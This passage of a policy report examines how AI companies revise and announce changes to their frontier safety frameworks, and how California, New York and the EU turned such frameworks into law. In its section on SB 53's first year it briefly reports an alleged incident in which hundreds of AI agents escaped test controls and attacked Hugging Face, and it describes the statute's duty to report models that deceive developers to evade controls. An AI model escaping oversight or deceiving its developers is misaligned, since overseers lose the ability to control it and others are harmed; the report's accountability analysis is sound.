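| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

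xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so Zhu left it out of the rates. This makes the industry look more open than it is. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 percent.

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. Leaving out the changes that went in both directions lowers this to 70 percent. Neither figure includes the 173 new commitments. If these are added to the strengthened ones, the gains slightly outnumber the losses. Judging whether a framework has become weaker overall would require deciding how much each commitment matters, but Zhu only counts them, so Anthropic's promise to pause counts the same as Microsoft's promise to regularly discuss improving its framework.

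The count is more informative for someone relying on a particular commitment. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, the next revision left about 43 percent materially unchanged, weakened or removed 43 percent, and strengthened 14 percent.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's 2026 framework and one of xAI's revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Zhu also traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but the changelog and version history did not identify two of them.

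People can still notice a change that a company doesn't announce. Under OpenAI's second framework, models fine-tuned from a less capable model would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, but the changelog did not mention this. The day after publication, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

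### What the changes look like

Google DeepMind substantially changed a one-sentence threshold between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" in this way and compares progress with "historical rates".

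The other two edits seem more important to me than the removal of "2x", which has received the most attention but was only an example. The baseline was fixed, but now it can rise, because a few years of faster progress will become part of the history that sets it. On a literal reading, a model that could accelerate research but has not yet done so no longer meets the definition. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) told readers in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

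Version 3.0 also replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lets the company consider rivals' safeguards when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough, with reasoning much like OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. But the revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. The announcement described these additions at length but did not clearly identify any of the 17 weakenings.

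The next revision mostly strengthened the framework. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team called it a meaningful improvement, mainly because it added thresholds for less extreme harm and required more protection against insiders. The reviewer still found little outside accountability and no explanation of who could block a release.

xAI mainly changed the verbs in its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that "would" in the February 2025 text had become "may" in several places by August. xAI had first promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but later said that it might give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The February document was a draft, which companies are entitled to rework, but it contained thresholds for cyber capability that the August version dropped. Grok 4, which xAI released in July,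 exceeded those thresholds.

Meta disclosed in its 2026 changelog that it had changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the old text. In March 2025, however, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the existing frontier. Zhu found nine such replacements across the industry, but only Meta's contained material changes.

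Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, it described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that reviews could now be half as frequent. Naver dropped its goal of evaluating models quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In its press release, it said that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace the single performance measure.

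Naver's change may be adaptation, because a sixfold rise in performance is a crude sign of danger. Zhu correctly counts it as a weakening under the coding rules, but that does not make it drift, because the rules don't cover whether the company had a good reason for the change.

### Do companies hide the bad news?

Companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. Structural secrecy, where information gets lost between departments, could explain incomplete changelogs, but it gives no obvious reason for them to leave out or obscure weakenings more often than strengthenings. Under decoupling, an organisation that wants to look responsible has a reason to emphasise what it has added. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that people who write changelogs may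 simply want to promote new features.

The difference depends on the measure, and it almost disappears on the lenient one, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they described weakenings more vaguely. This is still compatible with Zhu's explanation, since a company that wanted to make a weakening sound neutral might well choose words like "sharpened" and "adjusting".

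Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind. Without its two revisions, the strict figures are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although all the changes in one revision share a changelog. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but four of the eight contained no more than four strengthenings.

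The same pattern could also have an innocent explanation. Someone who writes a changelog with the new document open will see what it contains but may forget what was removed. Companies failed to clearly announce 74 percent of removals, which fits this explanation, but they also failed to clearly announce 62 percent of additions, which should have been easy to see.

The companies announced some of their most embarrassing changes, including Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment and OpenAI's clause on rivals. This counts against simple concealment, though neither company could have expected such a change to go unnoticed. A more fundamental problem is that Zhu compares two things a company says, while decoupling concerns what it does. The findings are consistent with decoupling, but testing for it would require evidence about conduct, and perhaps early drafts of the changelogs.

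### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model coded all 710 entries first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually. Three new runs then repeated the coding. Zhu re-examined all 249 entries where any run disagreed with the existing codes, had new model instances code those entries blind, and settled the remaining disagreements. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two models scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on the sample when judging whether a change was material and what had happened to the commitment. They scored only about 0.6 when judging whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced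 or partly announced.

The lenient rate is particularly uncertain because it fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The most secure finding is that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, since the coders agreed well on the direction of changes.

Zhu had a hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the data independently. All the models used came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, but the results do not favor the company. Its strict rate is 62 percent, close to the average, and 88 percent of its changed commitments were weakened or removed from the framework, compared with 67 percent at the other companies. Zhu has released the data so that others can check them. The study does not compare AI with other industries, so it is unclear whether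 64 percent is unusually high.

An entry can also mislead if read alone. Zhu records that in 2024 Anthropic silently replaced its promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But another entry quotes a promise in version 2.2, from 2025, to pause training until the required security was in place, so Anthropic had only narrowed its original promise.

### When the practice changes first

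Comparing documents cannot show whether a company follows them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, uses a site called Watchtower to log both edits to AI companies' policies and possible violations of them. Its reports do not show how often either occurs, because it does not sample systematically. It also favours stricter standards, so its readings of disputed rules need checking against the text. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of its cases.

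In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model with a dishonesty score of 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. According to Zhu, the June 2026 framework replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The document comparison shows only this last change, which came after the company had already interpreted the limit narrowly.

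One dispute about OpenAI concerned the existing wording of its framework rather than a revision. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having high cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the group answered that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

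Google changed its rule on when a model needs a new risk assessment shortly after applying it in a way that was disputed. In February 2026, the company updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.0 of Google's framework called for a new risk assessment if a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also done further evaluations.

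Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second condition, that the company must believe the improvement could materially undermine its grounds for considering the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, this possibility had been the reason for the assessment. The new rule is defensible, because a model can improve at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. It would also have made Google's position in February easier to defend, though there is no public evidence that the dispute prompted the edit.

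## What happens when laws are built on company frameworks?

When Google DeepMind narrowed its rule on new risk assessments in April 2026, California already required large AI developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. Developers that break their own frameworks can also face civil penalties under California law. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union asks for much the same documents under its AI Act. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. But the threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

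### How three governments made frameworks binding

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader 2024 bill and asked a group of experts for a different approach. Legislators narrowed SB 53 as well. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists late amendments that included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

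The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and risks from models used internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must explain how it approaches outside testing, but the law doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

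A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, publish a required document, or report a serious incident. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, or about catastrophic risks and how it manages them. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out different from California's law but ended up close to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of their own provisions. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The biggest remaining difference may be a new office in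 the state's Department of Financial Services. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, this office can write rules, so New York could later specify things that the law leaves to the companies.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet them. Unlike California's law, the code requires a framework to be state of the art and to define measurable tiers of risk, so the regulator has grounds to object when a framework is weak as well as when a company violates it. METR drew mainly on the code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which gives companies sample wording with blanks to fill in.

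| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What companies publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | Largely as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification, in public, within 30 days | Largely as in California | Full text to the regulator within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
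| Enforcement | The attorney general | The attorney general and the new office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law holds a company to a promise in its framework only until the company withdraws it. The company needs nobody's approval to change the framework, and although it must publish a justification, the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. On a literal reading, the company could also change a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

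### A second document for the regulators

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would follow SB 53 when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the new document would cover the company's legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

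OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document that the company keeps for the EU code.

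Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, so a single document would need both definitions. A separate voluntary policy also leaves room to experiment. Anthropic once missed an evaluation deadline by three days and reported the delay. If that deadline had been in a legal framework, the company would have been admitting to a possible violation.

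Keeping the two documents separate also lets companies try to choose which of their promises carry a penalty. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That also describes the voluntary policies fairly well, so California's attorney general could argue that a company has to comply with both documents. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies wherever a company makes them, including in a voluntary policy. But a broken promise doesn't prove that the company was misleading people when it made the promise.

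### What happened to OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the critical threshold shows what can happen when a company rewrites a commitment for regulators. OpenAI applied this promise to Astra in August 2026. The table compares the April 2025 voluntary text with the May 2026 legal text for a model with the most dangerous level of cyber capability.

| Part of the commitment | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Result |
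|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can break into many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, under the name "Tier 3" | Kept |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No release unless safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" | Kept |
| Further development | OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable | Narrowed |
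| Models covered | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models above those thresholds that OpenAI has released, and some internal ones | Narrowed |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions | No such clause | Dropped |

OpenAI's document now only implies a duty to halt. It allows OpenAI to approve further development when the risk is acceptable, so presumably OpenAI may not do so when the risk is unacceptable, but the document doesn't state that prohibition or specify what has to stop. The voluntary text would have given a prosecutor a stronger basis for a case. The fuller document that OpenAI prepared for the EU may contain a stricter duty, but the public can't read it.

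The last row shows a change in the opposite direction. The legal document omits the clause on rivals, so it gives OpenAI no stated right to relax its safeguards because another company has released a dangerous model. OpenAI could still consider competitors when it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Other parts of the legal document are more tentative. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory too, and OpenAI says that they may change substantially and that it "may" ask outside experts for help. OpenAI also adopted some procedures that are easier to check. It will assess the legal framework at least once every 12 months, and decide every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds it has not followed the EU code, it will draw up a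 plan to fix this.

### California's first year of enforcement

The first public dispute over compliance with California's AI safety law began in February 2026, when the Midas Project complained about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not yet have a separate legal document, so the dispute was about its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had explained how it interpreted the framework's "ambiguous" wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

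This dispute exposed a gap in SB 53's rule on changes to frameworks. If OpenAI had edited the sentence to say what it believed it meant, it might have had to publish a justification. By publishing its interpretation in a report about one model instead, it could follow a narrower rule without changing the framework. OpenAI may have been right about what the sentence originally meant, but a change in how a company reads its framework is harder for outsiders to spot than a change in the text, and SB 53 does not clearly treat a new interpretation as a modification. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

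Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July breach at Hugging Face was much more serious, but that SB 53 did not cover it, which Wiener has called a mistake. The statute defines the reporting duty narrowly. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

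Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, investigated the breach anyway. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

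The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. But a nuisance claim does not depend on what a company promised, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by writing a vaguer framework. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December.

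### What liability does to the wording

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". But Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, change it as needed and not lie about it. If Johnston is right, careful lawyers should advise their clients to promise very little.

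Anthropic's documents partly support this prediction. In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in July its compliance framework still listed both among the risks it covered. By then, the framework also covered harmful manipulation, which it had not listed in December and which the EU code requires companies to address. The legal documents therefore kept or restored risks that Anthropic and OpenAI had removed from their voluntary lists. This shows that the law can stop a company from ignoring a risk, but not that the company does much to address it.

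The same revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy shows the limits of Anthropic's prediction. In it, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, two months after praising the law. The promise was in the company's voluntary policy. Even if it had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish a justification, which it did anyway. SB 53 discourages companies from abandoning commitments quietly but still lets them do so openly.

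SB 53 may not prevent quiet changes either. Zhu found no account of any of xAI's revisions, including the latest, in June 2026, when the law was already in force. The law does not define a "material modification", so xAI may read the term more narrowly than Zhu did.

The best evidence for Johnston's view is that Microsoft went from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it yearly, a change it attributed to regulatory obligations. SB 53 and the EU code both require reviews at least every twelve months. A legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise, although not a very important one.

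OpenAI wrote "halt" in the document it regards as voluntary and "may be approved" in the one it wrote for regulators. Fear of liability is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that SB 53 asks for a description of the company's approach, and a description naturally contains fewer promises than a policy.

Vague wording also predates these penalties. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary phrases in most frameworks in 2025, and xAI had changed "would" to "may" by that August, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Companies might have prepared for a law they expected, but they also had commercial reasons to keep their options open.

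The size of the penalty matters for both predictions. Suppose a company considers promising 200 hours of outside testing before each release. It estimates a 20 percent chance of missing the target under pressure to launch and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of receiving the maximum penalty. In California, the expected cost of the promise is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $20,000 per release. That gives a company with $50 billion in revenue little reason either to keep the promise or to avoid making it. The EU's maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion, so the same odds give an expected cost of $30 million.

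The comparison is rough, because the Commission fines companies for breaching the AI Act and not simply for breaking a promise, and because California could count one failure as several violations. But it suggests that SB 53's penalties alone are too small to change how companies write their frameworks. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, such as Bonta's, probably worry them more. The EU's penalties are large enough to matter, but a company that responds with vague wording risks an objection from the AI Office, which reads the full text and can ask whether it is good enough.

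If nobody checks the quality of a company's promises, a law that enforces them seems most likely to produce minimal ones. ARI, an American policy group, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Banks could use their own value-at-risk models only after supervisors had approved them, but SB 53 has no such approval step.

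It is too early to say which prediction is more accurate. The compliance documents are less than a year old, New York's law has not taken effect, and the EU has had the power to impose fines only since August. California also still has choices to make about how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count how detailed frameworks must be among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies while the technology is changing quickly. Vague frameworks would be a serious failure by that standard because they produce little evidence.

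### Moving the decision to a regulator

Some legislators no longer want to rely on company documents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have proposed a stronger state law with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company could no longer clear a model for release by applying or rewriting its own threshold.

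## How have AI governance ideas changed in government hands?

Governments, like companies, adopt ideas that other people designed for a purpose and then apply them in their own way. One idea was to use computing power to pick out models that need scrutiny, and governments turned it into fixed numbers. California's law, for example, applies only to the largest models, and legislators defined "largest" with the same number as a federal order that Donald Trump had revoked eight months earlier. A second idea was a public institute that tests models, and both Britain and the United States have since renamed theirs. No government seems to have adopted a third idea, that states should deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

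### A cheap first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶.

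Heim and Koessler recommended training compute to regulators as a measure mainly because it is practical. It is cheap to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and a high threshold exempts small companies that can't afford such large training runs.

But they called compute "only a crude proxy" for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for risk. They proposed that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer should be able to drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

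Both papers appeared after the US government had chosen its compute threshold, so they partly defend a decision already made. But Heim had argued for compute thresholds in earlier work, and both papers clearly describe the limits of the idea.

Heim and Koessler expected regulators to keep changing compute thresholds, but thought it was not obvious whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. A regulator might raise it if the models just above it prove harmless, or if cheaper chips bring many small developers within its scope.

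### From filter to fixed number

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model and reduce its risks | In force |
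| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Published safety documents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A classified test of cyber ability | Voluntary early access for the government | In force |

The first two rules included most of the qualifications that Heim and Koessler wanted. The American order required the commerce secretary to update its technical conditions regularly. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

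The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful of models above 10²⁵. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, and notes that the act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

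### A capable model below the line

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how a fixed numerical threshold can exclude models it is meant to cover. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having high biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Help with biological and chemical weapons is one of the main dangers SB 53 addresses.

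*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 6.6 times the EU's threshold but 66 percent of California's. The EU would presume that GPT-5 poses systemic risk, while California would not count a similar model released today as a frontier model. OpenAI probably has larger models that bring the company under California's law anyway, but the law would not require a safety report for this one. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI, and if the true figure were about 50 percent higher, GPT-5 would cross California's threshold too.

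Epoch's figures also suggest that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's main model would have needed about 6 × 10²⁶ operations by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, needed roughly a ninth of that and was still far more capable than GPT-4.

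Part of the reason is that developers now get more ability out of a model after training, by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or combine several attempts. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would require 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might require only 10²⁴ with these methods. The model using these methods would be well below even the EU's threshold, because neither the AI Act nor the 2023 order counts the compute a model uses when answering. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, Heim and Koessler were too confident in 2024, when they thought improvements after the main training run were unlikely to make up for orders of magnitude less compute.

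### Has the threshold hardened?

There is a good case that the EU's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is becoming fixed. The AI Act uses it to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In 2023, the threshold described those models fairly well, but it now also covers many that are far behind. The Commission has a duty to keep the threshold current and a procedure for changing it, but has not changed it.

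There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold at 10²⁵. Companies want predictable rules, and dangerous abilities now require less compute, which may be a new reason to keep the threshold low. Raising it to 10²⁶ would have excluded GPT-5. If the Commission kept 10²⁵ because dangerous abilities require less compute, and said so, it would be adapting the rule without changing the text. Until it gives a reason, nobody can tell whether it is adapting the rule or neglecting it.

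In the United States, a new president repealed the 2023 threshold, as he was entitled to do. California's later 10²⁶ threshold isn't fixed yet either. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, so whether the threshold becomes fixed will depend on whether legislators act on those recommendations.

The federal government has since taken a different approach. In the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told officials to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.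 The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licences.

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler wanted such tests at the second stage, after a simple filter had shown regulators which models to examine. Under the 2026 order, the government instead depends on developers to come forward, the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and the threshold isn't public. The order also has a narrower purpose than the one Trump revoked, so it is better described as a new policy than as an adaptation of the old one.

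### Two institutes and five names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI summit. The government wanted it to test new models before and after release, and to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The same week, the Biden administration announced an American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop testing guidelines and evaluate models.

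The table compares the two bodies. The money and staffing figures come mainly from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026, an Associated Press story), HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
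| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Name in late 2026 | Unchanged | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, or eight times the American figure | $10 million |
| Funding decisions in 2026 | An extra £120 million, about two years' budget | A House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding |
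| Leadership | Two directors | An acting head since July |

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from its original remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected in particular to the exclusion of bias.

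Most of the other work has continued. The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It has published a large study of how AI models persuade people, which is not closely related to security in the narrow sense. It has found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article links the new funding to security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

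In the British case, then, the name changed while most of the work stayed the same, so the case doesn't fit mutation. The government announced the one loosening. The growth in testing is adaptation, since it serves the 2023 purpose as models become more dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government tests, are supplying up to £200 million in model credits to a separate government laboratory for biosecurity. Selznick would have asked what the companies get in return. There is no public sign that the institute has gone easier on either company, but the arrangement gives both some leverage over the government, since they could withdraw the credits.

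### The American centre loses ground

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute in June 2025. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would support innovation. He said it would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments. The renaming openly changed the institute's purpose, but much of the technical work continued, including model testing. That autumn, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

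In April 2026, the centre's new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Meanwhile, authority moved to other parts of government. The June order let the NSA decide which models to cover and required officials only to consult the Commerce Department about the process. In the autumn, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the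 centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has only $10 million a year. The NSA also has expertise in cyberattacks that a standards agency lacks. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

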